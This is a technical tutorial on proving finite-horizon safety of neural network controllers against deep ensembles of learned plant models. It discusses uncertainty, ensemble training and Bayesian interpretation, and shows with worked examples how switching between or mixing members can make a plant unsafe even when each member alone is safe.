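# Verifying a neural controller against the members of a deep ensemble of plant models

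## Checking a neural controller on learned plant models

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system, which control engineers call the plant. The plant might be a drone, a chemical reactor or a cart with a pole balanced on top. The controller takes measurements of the plant as input and outputs a command, often many times a second. Verifying the controller means proving, rather than testing, that it keeps the plant out of dangerous conditions. This proof needs a mathematical model of the plant. When nobody can write one down from physics, engineers learn it from recorded data, and the proof is then about the learned model. One response is to learn several models, treat each as a candidate for the plant, and require a proof for all of them. How much assurance this gives about the real plant depends on how the candidates relate to it.

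The state is the list of numbers that describes the plant at one moment, such as positions and speeds. A controller π takes a state and returns an action, and a model f takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Connecting the two gives the closed loop, in which each new state goes back to the controller to produce the next action. In their tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write this loop as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)), so the next state depends only on the current one. If f and π are both networks, the loop is a larger network, and tools that prove facts about networks apply to it.

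Safety here means safety over a finite horizon. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines it using a set of initial states, a number of steps T, and a set of unsafe states for each step from 0 to T. The loop is safe if no run from any allowed initial state is in the unsafe set at any of those steps. This does not guarantee safety after step T. A stronger approach is to find a set of safe states that the loop can never leave, which would guarantee safety for all time. However, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, report that this is extremely hard beyond the simplest dynamics, so they consider safety over K steps instead. In their example, a drone needs 50 steps to get past a series of obstacles.

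The reachable set at a given step contains all states the closed loop can be in at that step, from any allowed initial state. Computing it exactly is intractable in general for neural networks, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a larger set of simple shape that is guaranteed to contain it. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the loop is safe at that step. If it does contain some, the check is inconclusive, because the loop may never reach them.

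### One step in numbers

A toy loop has a single state variable x. The model adds the action u to the state, so the next state is x′ = x + u. The controller is one neuron, u = −ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The initial state may be anywhere in [0, 2].

Interval propagation computes bounds from this range one operation at a time. The quantity x − 1 lies in [−1, 1]. ReLU maps that to [0, 1], so u lies in [−1, 0]. Adding the ranges of x and u gives the range [−1, 2] for x′.

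The answer is correct but much too wide. A state of at most 1 stays where it is, and any larger state moves to exactly 1, so the true reachable set is [0, 1]. The excess comes from the addition, which pairs x = 0 with u = −1 even though the controller outputs −1 only at x = 2. It grows with each step, so the interval is [−2, 2] after two steps and [−20, 2] after 20, while the true state stays in [0, 1]. The intervals would be enough to prove safety if the unsafe states were those above 2.5, but not if they were those below −5, even though the state never becomes negative.

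Practical verifiers do better by tracking how u depends on x. Li and colleagues describe linear bounds that do this, and the best of these bounds recover [0, 1] exactly in the toy loop.

### From the model to the plant

All of this takes f as given. Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that the transition function is a ReLU network and that the verifier has it. The result therefore shows only that if the plant moves as f does, no unsafe state occurs within K steps. The recorded data give direct evidence about that condition only at the recorded states and actions.

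Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that recorded transitions alone cannot bound what a smooth plant does away from the data. Suppose a run passes through a state and action with no sample in a small ball around them. Given any smooth plant that fits the data, adding a smooth bump of height a to one coordinate of its next state, only inside the ball, produces a second plant, and subtracting the same bump produces a third. These two new plants fit every recorded transition and follow the same path up to the ball, but one step later they are 2a apart in that coordinate. Any interval that contains both outcomes has a half-width of at least a, and the data put no limit on a. If the coordinate matters for safety, a method that must be right about every plant consistent with the data must therefore either decline to certify or return an infinitely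 wide set.

(Their theorem concerns a fixed sequence of actions, with no controller in the loop. Feedback doesn't help, though. Until the ball, the two plants have gone through identical states, so the controller has output identical actions.)

The solution is to assume something about how the dynamics behave between the samples. Huang and colleagues assume a bound on how fast the model's error can change as the state and action change. The user has to get this bound from another source, such as physics with known parameter ranges. Recorded transitions can disprove the bound, but they can't prove that it holds away from the recorded points.

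Most plants have no such bump, but when a controller is trained on a learned model, the model's errors are not random with respect to the controller. Training searches for actions that score well in the model, and some score well only because the model is wrong there. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) call this model exploitation in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, a position paper on reinforcement learning with learned models. In their formulation, the controller's expected return on the real system may be lower than its return in the model by as much as C, which grows with the mismatch between the model and the system. A proof on that same model has the same problem, because it assumes the model's errors in the controller's favour are true.

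There are standard ways to allow for error. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, list sensing errors, modelling errors and outside disturbances as reasons the true state may differ from the estimate, and they represent this uncertainty as a box of possible initial states. The box covers model error only to the extent that the same model, started from another state in the box, would end up where the plant does. Akinwande and colleagues add a disturbance at every step, which can take any value in a fixed set regardless of its previous value. If that set is large enough to contain the model's error, the proof extends to the plant. This requires a bound on the error and treats the error as if it were noise.

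### Noise and ignorance

Noise and ignorance both make predictions uncertain, but they behave differently over time. Noise is randomness in the plant or its sensors, such as gusts of wind. Ignorance is the modeller's uncertainty about which function governs the plant. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) use the usual terms, aleatoric for noise and epistemic for ignorance. They also give the usual test for telling them apart, which is that unlimited data should eliminate ignorance but not noise.

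A cart whose friction nobody has measured still has some definite friction, and it has the same friction at step 1 and at step 20. That is the sense in which ignorance is the same at every step. The model's error can still change in size as the state changes, because the error is a function of state and action. But a loop that returns to the same state and action meets the same error again, whereas noise takes a fresh value. (A plant that heats up or wears out during the run breaks this assumption, which Chua and colleagues make explicitly.)

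Suppose a model misplaces a cart by 0.1 cm per step, always in the same unknown direction. If the errors simply add, the cart is 2 cm from its predicted position after 20 steps. If a coin flip chose the direction at every step instead, most of the errors would cancel. The typical deviation would be 0.1 × √20, or about 0.45 cm, and the deviation would exceed 1.5 cm in roughly one run in 2,500. Someone who modeled the fixed but unknown direction as a new coin flip at each step would therefore consider a deviation above 1.5 cm very unlikely, even though it is certain to occur.

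In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) compute lower bounds on the probability that a controlled system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. Their plant model is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, and they note that their framework redraws the weights at every time step. The bounds may not hold for a plant whose dynamics are unknown but fixed, because its probability of failure can be higher.

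Worst-case calculations err in the opposite direction. They allow the model error to change at every step, which includes the case where it stays the same, so the resulting set is never too small but may be far too big. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) attribute the conservatism of most robust control methods to step-by-step propagation, which can't use the fact that the unknown dynamics don't change. They instead sample whole dynamics functions from a Gaussian process (a statistical model of the plant that assigns probabilities to functions), run each one unchanged over the horizon, and require the constraints to hold for all of them jointly.

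### Several candidates in place of one

A deep ensemble offers a similar supply of candidate functions. It consists of several neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced it in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as an easy way to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. They gave each network the full dataset in its own shuffled order, and recommended five networks as a default. Training can arrive at many different sets of weights, so networks that start differently generally learn different functions. The hope is that these functions agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce.

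Chua and colleagues applied ensembles to plant dynamics, with a somewhat different training recipe, and also found five networks sufficient. They describe an ensemble as "a collection of plausible models". They tried keeping one network for a whole simulated run and drawing a new one at every step, and the choice made only minor differences to their controllers' performance. It matters much more for a proof of safety, because a proof for each method covers a different set of plants.

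The proposal is to replace the single plant model with M candidates f₁, …, f_M, the members of the ensemble. The controller passes if its closed loop with every member stays outside the unsafe set, from every allowed initial state and at every step up to the horizon. Each member stays fixed for the whole run, which is the right way to represent ignorance about the plant. A disturbance set in each member's loop accounts for any noise in the plant. Stricter versions also allow weighted averages of the members, or let the plant switch from one member to another between steps.

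Checking a controller against several models is attractive because a controller that looks safe only through a favourable error in one model will probably fail on another that errs differently. The check doesn't help when all the models err the same way, which can happen because they share their data and usually their architecture. The five members are also very few of the functions that fit the data, so their agreement does not rule out the plants with bumps.

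Methods that derive guarantees from a set of sampled or trained models assume some link between the models and the plant. Prajapat and colleagues calculate how many samples make it likely that at least one is close to the real dynamics everywhere. They assume that the unknown part of the dynamics belongs to a particular class of smooth functions, with a known bound on its complexity, and they rely on properties of Gaussian processes that don't carry over directly to five trained networks. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) builds reachable sets from an ensemble, within a region where the ensemble is considered certain enough. It assumes, among other things, that the ensemble is a consistent and unbiased estimator there, which roughly means that the members scatter around the real dynamics instead of all sitting off to one side.

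### A cart and a pole

A single case will serve to make the procedure concrete. A cart runs on a rail with a pole hinged to its top, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. The state has 4 variables: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. A state is unsafe if the pole leans too far or the cart gets too near the end of the rail. The ensemble has 5 members and the horizon is 20 steps. (Chua and colleagues used steps of 0.02 seconds for their cart-pole, at which rate 20 steps take 0.4 seconds.)

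As a hypothetical example, suppose the verifier proves the controller safe on all 5 members over 20 steps, with a margin of 0.3 normalised units. The margin is the smallest distance between any over-approximated reachable set and the nearest unsafe state, across all members and steps. Each state variable is divided by its own fixed scale so that metres and radians are comparable. Whether 0.3 is large enough depends on how far the real cart and pole can stray from the members in 20 steps, and verification on the members provides no information about that.

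The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Record transitions of the plant (state, action, next state) and train M networks on them.
2. Decide which plants the ensemble stands for: the members alone, or their weighted averages too, and whether the choice may change during a run.
3. Connect the controller to these candidates and run a verifier over the horizon.
4. Read the result, which may be a proof with some margin, a counterexample, or no verdict.
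5. Test on fresh data from the real plant whether its next states fall within the range of the members' predictions.
6. Bound the distance that remains between the plant and the ensemble, and check that the margin can absorb it.
7. Keep checking these assumptions while the controller is running.

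## Training members that can serve as candidate plants

Standard training optimizes each member only to match the recorded data. Any differences between members come from randomness in the training procedure, so what the engineer randomizes determines which kinds of uncertainty about the plant the ensemble can represent.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula for the spread of the members' predictions at a state s and action a. The spread is the average of the squared distances ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖² over the M members, where μ(s, a) is the mean of their predictions. The verifier doesn't need the spread, but if it is close to zero at every state the closed loop reaches, verifying five members is hardly better than verifying one.

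### What each member learns to predict

Training adjusts a network's weights to minimise a loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the recorded next states. The simplest loss, the squared error, pushes the prediction towards the average next state for each state and action, but does not estimate the noise around that average.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead gave each network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and minimised ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), where y is the recorded value. The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises a small variance when the error is large. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so σ estimates the noise. In verification, μ can serve as the candidate plant and σ can help size the disturbance set.

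This works only if the code minimises the right loss. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt a published dynamics model of a four-legged robot and the five-member ensemble that its follow-up added. The published code drew a random sample from each predicted distribution and took its squared error, which on average equals (μ − y)² + σ² and so is smallest at σ = 0 whatever the data. On artificial data with known noise, this loss produced a σ 22 times too small, while the likelihood loss above recovered the noise to within about 2%. An engineer who took a disturbance set from a model trained with the faulty loss would verify the controller on an almost noiseless plant.

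Another choice is how many steps the loss covers. Most dynamics models are trained on single steps, each starting from a recorded state, which is called teacher forcing. Rollout training feeds the model its own predictions, as the closed loop does, so the loss includes errors that build up over several steps. Singh compared the two on ten recorded episodes, holding each out once. After 368 steps, the teacher-forced model's error was 5.9 times that of the rollout-trained model, which had the lower error on all ten episodes. At a single step, teacher forcing was slightly better. The advantage of rollout training grew with the horizon, so it would probably be smaller over the cart-pole's 20 steps.

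None of these losses makes the members differ. With the same starting weights, the same data in the same order and deterministic arithmetic, training would produce five identical networks.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Ensemble members differ mainly because they start from different random weights. The loss has many local minima, and different starts can lead to different ones. Shuffling the data adds more variation, because each weight update is estimated from a small batch and the order of the batches affects the path of training. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, point out that ordinary ensembles have no other source of variation and no guarantee that their members will differ. They also cite evidence that very large networks depend less on their starting weights, which makes the members more alike.

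Random starts and shuffling show how much the answer depends on the training run, but not how much it would change if the engineer had recorded different data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separated these effects by training ensembles on many randomly reweighted copies of a dataset. On four classification tasks, the uncertainty from reweighting was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the uncertainty from random seeds. Ordinary ensembles captured most of the uncertainty from seeds and, by construction, none of the uncertainty from reweighting. Their theory assumes that some setting of the network's weights matches reality exactly, and they did not test dynamics models, so the proportions may be quite different for a plant.

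Bootstrap resampling can add some of the missing variation among members. Each member trains on N transitions drawn with replacement from the N recorded ones, so it sees about 63% of the distinct transitions. Chua and colleagues did this with their dynamics ensembles. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their networks worse, since each had less data to learn from. Jain and Bates used random weights on the data points, which keeps all of them in the training set. For a plant, it makes more sense to resample whole runs than single transitions, because a member that loses the transition at step 37 but keeps those at steps 36 and 38 has lost almost no information. Resampling cannot show what would happen in conditions that no run visited.

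Training M separate networks takes M times as much computation as training one, so some designs share most of the network. A common trunk turns the input into a list of features, and M small output layers, called heads, each make a prediction from them. The heads can use these features differently, but they can't recover information about the state that the trunk has dropped. In the robot ensemble that Singh examined, each member shared 89% of its parameters with all the others. The spread of predictions from fully separate networks was closer to their actual errors, though still too small.

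Randomised prior functions deliberately add disagreement between members. Each member is the sum of a trainable network gₘ and a fixed, untrained random network pₘ. At the data points, gₘ learns to cancel pₘ, so the members agree there. Away from the data, training does not force gₘ to cancel pₘ, so the differences between the random networks tend to remain. The drawback is that the scale of pₘ largely determines the spread in those regions, and the engineer has no data from which to choose that scale.

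D'Angelo and Fortuin push the members apart during training by adding a term to each update that repels a member from the others. Repelling the weights is not enough, because two networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so another version of the method compares the members' predictions. However, it compares them on batches of training data, so it controls their behaviour far from the data only indirectly.

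Members can also have different architectures. The definition of deep ensembles in *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) allows this, although most ensembles use a single architecture. Mixing network sizes, activation functions or input histories can reveal errors caused by a limitation of one particular design, but only if at least one member is free of that limitation. The other choices described in this section cannot reveal such errors.

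### Errors that leave no spread

Suppose the cart's motor weakens as it warms up. A push u changes the cart's velocity by u when the motor is cold and by 0.8u when it is hot. Half the recordings come from each condition, but they don't include the temperature. Squared-error training then teaches all five members to predict the average, 0.9u, so they agree on a value that is wrong at both temperatures. Using new random seeds, more members or more data of the same kind would give the same result.

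A member with a variance output would model the discrepancy as noise with a standard deviation of 0.1|u|. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) describes the same effect in networks for particle physics, where the variance output absorbs the network's systematic error along with the noise in the data. A worst-case disturbance set of ±0.1|u| would still cover both motors, but noise redrawn at every step would misrepresent them because a hot motor tends to stay hot.

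Networks that are too small cause a similar problem. In the same study, small networks had a bias that ensembling could not remove, and only a more expressive network reduced it much. *Biased Dreams* (2026), which examines uncertainty in learned dynamics models, accordingly accepts the usual assumption that agreement among members indicates a reliable model only if the network has enough capacity to represent the dynamics.

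The effect of gaps in the data is less predictable. Members may disagree there because the data don't constrain them, but they may also extrapolate in the same way. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles to forecast El Niño in climate simulations. When a warming climate moved the inputs away from the training data, disagreement rose along with the errors. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports the opposite for graph networks, where independently initialized members converged to very similar predictions, even on shifted data where the errors grew. It would take an experiment to determine which result a cart-pole ensemble would resemble.

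The members also share the chance features of their training dataset. If the recordings happen to contain unusually gentle pushes, all five members learn from them. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, notes in a footnote that the networks are not statistically independent when the dataset is treated as random.

### Whether the members are draws from a posterior

A credible set is a set of dynamics that contains the real one with a stated probability. That probability depends on a prior, which is a distribution over possible dynamics before seeing the data. Bayes' rule reweights the prior by how well each possibility explains the data, and the result is the posterior. An ensemble of five members cannot be a credible set under an ordinary posterior, because the posterior spreads its probability over a continuum and gives any five points a probability of zero. The members might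 still be fair draws from the posterior, which is a weaker property. If they are, verifying the controller against them gives evidence about how probable a failure is.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) makes the best-known case for a Bayesian interpretation of deep ensembles. A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all possible network weights w in proportion to their posterior probability given the data D: p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw. Weights near the same local minimum give similar predictions, so sampling one minimum thoroughly adds little to the average, whereas an ensemble samples several minima. In a one-dimensional regression problem, Wilson and Izmailov compared an ensemble of 50 networks with a nearly exact Bayesian calculation. The ensemble matched the calculation more closely than did a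 standard approximation centred on a single minimum, which was badly overconfident between clusters of data.

Their argument concerns the average, and they say that an accurate average does not require samples from the posterior. This is a serious limitation for verification. Suppose the only unknown is a constant push on the cart, and its posterior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An ensemble of two members, at −1 and +1, matches the posterior's mean and variance, but the posterior gives a 32% probability to pushes outside that range. A controller that fails whenever the push exceeds 2 would pass on both members, although the posterior probability of failure is 2.3%.

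Good predictive scores are therefore weak evidence that the members represent the range of possible plants. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) discusses work by Abe and colleagues in which a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble also matched the quality of the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. This weakens the evidence further, because the ensemble's success may come more from accuracy than from diversity.

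Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, explain how an ensemble approximates the posterior over network weights. Training with a penalty on large weights finds a local peak of the posterior if the prior on the weights is a normal distribution centred on zero. The ensemble then replaces the posterior with M equally probable points, one at each peak found. They call this a "crude approximation" because it omits the width of the peaks and can seriously understate the uncertainty about the function. Their remedy places a normal distribution around each member's final-layer weights and computes its width after training. An engineer could draw extra candidate plants from these distributions without retraining, but the distributions are unbounded, so no finite set of draws can cover them fully.

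Training doesn't find the posterior's peaks in proportion to their probability, so the ensemble members aren't a reasonable sample from the posterior. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps, the probability that a member ends in a given local minimum equals the probability that its random start lies in the region from which training leads to that minimum. Suppose that 95% of starts lead to functions of type A and 5% to type B, while the posterior gives each type 50%. All five members of an ensemble will then be of type A with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%. Adding members gives a better estimate of the distribution that training produces, which need not resemble the posterior. Training thousands of members would reveal type B, but in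 about 5% of them instead of 50%.

D'Angelo and Fortuin raise the same objection. In their one-dimensional regression, standard ensembles showed too little uncertainty between clusters of data, whereas Wilson and Izmailov had found them adequate, so the answer depends on the setup even in toy problems. With the repulsion term, the members converge to the posterior as their number goes to infinity, but this result is little guide to how an ensemble of five behaves. Wild and colleagues compared ordinary ensembles with versions that add noise and repulsion, and no method won consistently on real datasets. They attribute this to the number of minima. When there are far more minima than members, each member settles near one and stays there, whichever method trained it.

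Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by dropping the fixed prior. Empirical Bayes instead chooses the prior that makes the observed data most probable. If any prior is allowed, the best ones put all their probability on the weights that fit the data best. Those weights all explain the data equally well, so applying Bayes' rule doesn't change their probabilities, and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the best possible fit is then an exact posterior.

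On this account the five members are a 100% credible set, but only because the prior, chosen after seeing the data, gave every other plant zero probability. A single best-fitting network would be a 100% credible set by the same argument. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues concede that such priors may be too strong, since they make Bayesian inference trivial. Their account does not contradict Wild and colleagues, who hold the prior fixed. An engineer who wants to say "the plant is in this set with 95% probability" needs a prior that gave other plants some probability, so the fixed-prior results are the relevant ones for that claim.

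### How many members

Deep ensembles commonly have five to ten members, usually because adding more no longer improves predictions. McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles of 100 networks and found that predictive skill levelled off at about 10 to 20 members.

Extra members keep improving a worst-case check for longer than they improve an average, because the worst case depends on the extremes. If the members' predictions for one coordinate of the next state are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, a new member's prediction falls outside the range of the existing M with probability 2/(M + 1), since all M + 1 predictions are equally likely to be the largest, and likewise the smallest. This probability is 33% for the sixth member and still 9.5% for the twenty-first. If the distribution is normal, the expected width of the range grows from 2.3 standard deviations with 5 members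 to 3.1 with 10 and 5.0 with 100.

A sixth member strengthens the test but requires another training run and another verifier run. It extends the range of plants tested only to other functions that the same training could produce. In the motor example, even a hundred members would cluster around 0.9u. If only a few members can be trained and verified, it is probably better to vary their architectures or the subsets of the runs they are trained on than to vary only the seed.

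### An entry test for members

A worst-case check rejects a controller if it fails on any member, so a badly trained member can cause the check to reject a good controller by behaving in ways that the data already rule out. If the check also covers mixtures of members, the bad member distorts those too. Each member should therefore pass a test on held-out data before it counts as a candidate plant.

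The test should cover the verification horizon. For the cart-pole, it would start a member at a recorded state, feed it the recorded actions for 20 steps while it runs on its own predictions, and compare the result with the recording. One-step accuracy is a poor substitute. In Singh's comparison, the teacher-forced model was slightly better than the rollout-trained one at one step, but over 368 steps its error was 3.8, against 0.54 for the rollout-trained model and 0.94 for a simple baseline that always predicts the average of the training data. That baseline is too easy to beat over the cart-pole's 0.4 seconds, so a fairer one would assume that all velocities stay constant.

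The threshold has to allow for the pole's instability. When a uniform 1-metre pole stands upright on a heavy cart, a small error in its starting angle grows by a factor of about 2.4 in 0.4 seconds. Even a perfect model would show that much growth if the angle sensor were slightly off.

Data-handling mistakes can ruin the test. The held-out data should be whole runs, because neighbouring transitions are nearly duplicates. Singh found that 352 training windows in the robot dataset joined the end of one episode to the start of the next because the file did not mark the boundaries. The published evaluation code also paired each state with the previous step's action, which raised the one-step error by 55%. An engineer might reject sound members because of a bug like that.

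Only errors against recorded data should count against a member. The ensemble is meant to include members that fit the held-out runs but disagree with the others elsewhere, and removing one as an outlier would shrink the spread where it matters most. The engineer should also fix the threshold before running the verifier, or they may be tempted to reject whichever member the controller fails on. If a member fails the entry test, the engineer can train a replacement from a new seed, and should report how many members the test rejected.

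## Deciding which plants the ensemble stands for

After training five members, an engineer still has to decide which plants a proof about them should cover. The real plant might be one of the members or lie between them, and it might resemble different members at different times in a run. A controller can be safe under one of these assumptions and unsafe under another.

### Four readings of one ensemble

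With the controller π in the loop, member m sends state x to Fₘ(x) = fₘ(x, π(x)). A mixture is a weighted average of these predictions, with weights λ₁, …, λ_M that are non-negative and sum to 1. The hull is the set of all mixtures at a given state and action. There are four ways to read the ensemble as a set of plants:

- Fixed member: xₜ₊₁ = Fₘ(xₜ), with the same m at every step.
- Fixed mixture: xₜ₊₁ = Σₘ λₘFₘ(xₜ), with the same weights at every step.
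- Switching: xₜ₊₁ = Fₘ₍ₜ₎(xₜ), where an adversary picks the member m(t) anew at every step.
- Varying mixture: xₜ₊₁ = Σₘ λₘ(t)Fₘ(xₜ), where an adversary picks the weights anew at every step.

The adversary is just a way to express the worst case. The controller passes if no sequence of choices leads to an unsafe state. (Random switching, which some methods use when training a controller, only samples these sequences.)

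Terminology differs between fields. *Polytopic uncertainty for linear systems* (Vlassis and Jungers, 2013) distinguishes "fixed" from "switching" uncertainty, but under its "switching" uncertainty the plant can be any point of the hull at every step, which corresponds to the varying mixture here.

A fixed member is both a fixed mixture with all the weight on one member and a switching run that never switches. The varying mixture contains the other three readings, so a proof for it covers them all. Fixed mixture and switching overlap, but neither contains the other. Suppose the state x starts at 0, and one member predicts x + 1 as the next state while the other predicts x − 1. Switching can produce the path 0, 1, 0, but no fixed mixture can, because it moves the state by the same amount at every step. The equal-weight mixture stays at 0, which switching cannot do.

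The choice of ensemble member or mixture can't change within a single step, so switching members gives the same possible next states as keeping one member, and varying the mixture gives the same possible next states as keeping it fixed. One-step predictions therefore can't show whether the choice should be fixed or allowed to vary between steps.

### Two stable members that are unsafe together

Suppose the state is (x, y) and two members have the closed-loop matrices A₁ = [[0, c], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [c, 0]], with c > 0. Member 1 sends (x, y) to (cy, 0), and member 2 sends it to (0, cx). Under either member alone, the state reaches (0, 0) within two steps, however large c is.

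A fixed mixture with weight λ on member 1 has the matrix [[0, λc], [(1 − λ)c, 0]]. Its eigenvalues are ±c√(λ(1 − λ)), and the state shrinks to zero over time if both are smaller than 1 in magnitude. The square root is largest at λ = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, so the eigenvalues are at most c/2 in magnitude and every fixed mixture is stable if c is below 2.

If the members alternate, starting from (0, 1), member 1 gives (c, 0) and member 2 then gives (0, c²). Every further pair of steps multiplies the state by c². For c between 1 and 2, switching is therefore unstable even though every fixed mixture is stable. Above 2, mixtures with nearly equal weights are unstable too. *Polynomial Norms* (2017) uses this pair of matrices with c = 2 to show that stable members do not guarantee stability under switching.

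Suppose c = 1.5 and a state is unsafe if either coordinate exceeds 2. Over 20 steps from (0, 1), the four readings give:

| Reading | Stable for | Largest coordinate at c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed member | every c | 1.5 |
| Fixed mixture | c below 2 | 1.5 |
| Switching | c below 1 | about 3,325 |
| Varying mixture | c below 1 | about 3,325 |

Both members pass with at least 0.5 to spare, yet a single switch between them after the first step takes the plant to 2.25, past the limit. We could not have predicted this from the individual members' margins. Likewise, the cart-pole's margin of 0.3 applies only to the fixed members, because the verifier checked no other plants.

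The members' reachable sets can't replace a check on mixtures either. After two steps both members are at (0, 0), and so is the average of their states, but the equal-weight mixture is at (0, 0.5625). The mixture is a different plant, and its trajectory is not the average of the members' trajectories.

For linear closed loops, stability under switching between members implies stability under every mixture of them, fixed or varying. The joint spectral radius of a set of matrices is the fastest long-run growth per step that any sequence of them can produce, and it equals c in this example. *Switching-Geometry Analysis of Deflated Q-Value Iteration* (2026) includes a short proof that adding all mixtures to a finite set of matrices leaves this number unchanged. The proof expands a product of k mixtures into a weighted average of products of k members. The average cannot be larger than the largest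 of those products, so varying mixtures grow no faster than switching. *Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius* uses the same expansion to show that no fixed mixture has a spectral radius above the joint one.

The expansion also helps over a finite horizon. From a given initial state, the state a varying mixture reaches after k steps is a weighted average of the states switching can reach in the same number of steps. If the set of safe states is convex (every weighted average of safe states is also safe), a safety proof for switching also covers varying mixtures. Simple limits on the pole's angle and the cart's position define a convex set. The argument fails for neural networks because they are not linear.

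### The mean plant

The mean of the members' predictions is the fixed mixture with equal weights, so it is one more plant in the hull. Verifying the controller on the mean alone ignores how much the members disagree. Two ensembles with the same mean would get the same result even if one's members agreed to within a millimetre and the other's were a metre apart. In the two-matrix example with c = 1.5, the mean never exceeds its initial value of 1, so the controller would pass with a limit of 1.2 even though member 1 reaches 1.5.

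The mean can also fail when every member passes. Let h(x) = 5·max(0, 1 − |x|), a tent-shaped function that a small ReLU network can represent exactly. Suppose one member predicts h(x) + 1 and the other h(x) − 1, the run starts at x = 2, and states beyond ±3 are unsafe. The members go to 1 and −1 respectively and stay there. Switching between members is also safe, since it only moves between 1 and −1. But the mean goes from 2 to 0, where h peaks, and then to 5, which is unsafe.

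So for nonlinear members, a proof for switching between members doesn't cover mixtures of them, even with a convex safe set. The problem is simpler with obstacles. If one member predicts that a drone will pass to the left of a tree and another predicts that it will pass to the right, the average of the two predicted paths may go into the tree.

### Fast switching in continuous time

The difference between switching and mixing shrinks as the steps get shorter. In continuous time, each member gives a velocity instead of a next state. If an adversary follows member 1 for a fraction λ of a short interval and member 2 for the rest, the plant moves almost as if it had followed the mixture with weights λ and 1 − λ. The error is of order δ² for an interval of length δ, and a run of fixed length contains about 1/δ such intervals, so the total error is of order δ and can be made as small as desired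 by switching faster. The adversary can also imitate a varying mixture by changing λ from one interval to the next.

The Filippov–Ważewski relaxation theorem makes this precise. For every trajectory of the varying mixture over a finite time, there are switching trajectories that start from the same state and stay arbitrarily close to it throughout (Ingalls, Sontag and Wang, 2018, *An Infinite-Time Relaxation Theorem for Differential Inclusions*). The theorem requires the set of available velocities to change at a bounded rate as the state changes, which holds for ReLU networks on any bounded region. Ingalls and colleagues give a counterexample to the result over infinite time, but prove that an approximation for all time still exists if the switching trajectory may start from a slightly different state.

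So if every switching trajectory stays at least a distance d from the unsafe set over a finite horizon, every trajectory of a varying mixture does too. An engineer working in continuous time therefore doesn't have to choose between switching and varying mixtures. *Common Polynomial Lyapunov Functions for Linear Switched Systems* (Mason, Boscain and Chitour, 2004) proves the corresponding result for linear systems, whose stability depends only on the hull of the matrices. The engineer still has to choose between the fixed and varying readings, because the theorem does not make fixed mixtures equivalent to varying ones.

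The cart-pole's members predict in steps of 0.02 seconds, and the adversary can switch only once per step, so the theorem holds for them only approximately. If two members predict constant cart velocities 0.1 metres per second apart, alternating between them keeps the cart within 1 millimetre of their average path. The theorem doesn't apply to the tent example because its state jumps by several units in one step.

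### Boxes and ellipsoids around the members

The hull can be awkward to compute with, and two simpler sets can take its place. One is the outer box, defined by only the smallest and largest predictions for each coordinate of the next state. The box always contains the hull, so a proof for the box also covers every mixture.

The box is larger because it lets each coordinate come from a different member. In the two-matrix example, it contains the point (cy, cx), whose first coordinate comes from member 1 and whose second comes from member 2. A plant that always goes to that point has eigenvalues ±c, so it is unstable when c exceeds 1, even though it never switches. In the cart-pole's four dimensions, the hull of five predictions fills at most one eighth of the box around them, and much less if the predictions lie close to a diagonal line.

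An ellipsoid can follow such a diagonal. It consists of the points z with (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) ≤ r², where μ is the mean of the members' predictions and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) build boxes, hulls and ellipsoids from ensembles, choosing r so that the ellipsoid contains a given share of the members. Their ensembles estimate the long-term reward of each action instead of the next state, but the geometry is the same. They also prove that taking the ensemble's lowest estimate for each action, as is common, amounts to using the box, and object that this practice ignores how the estimates for different actions vary together.

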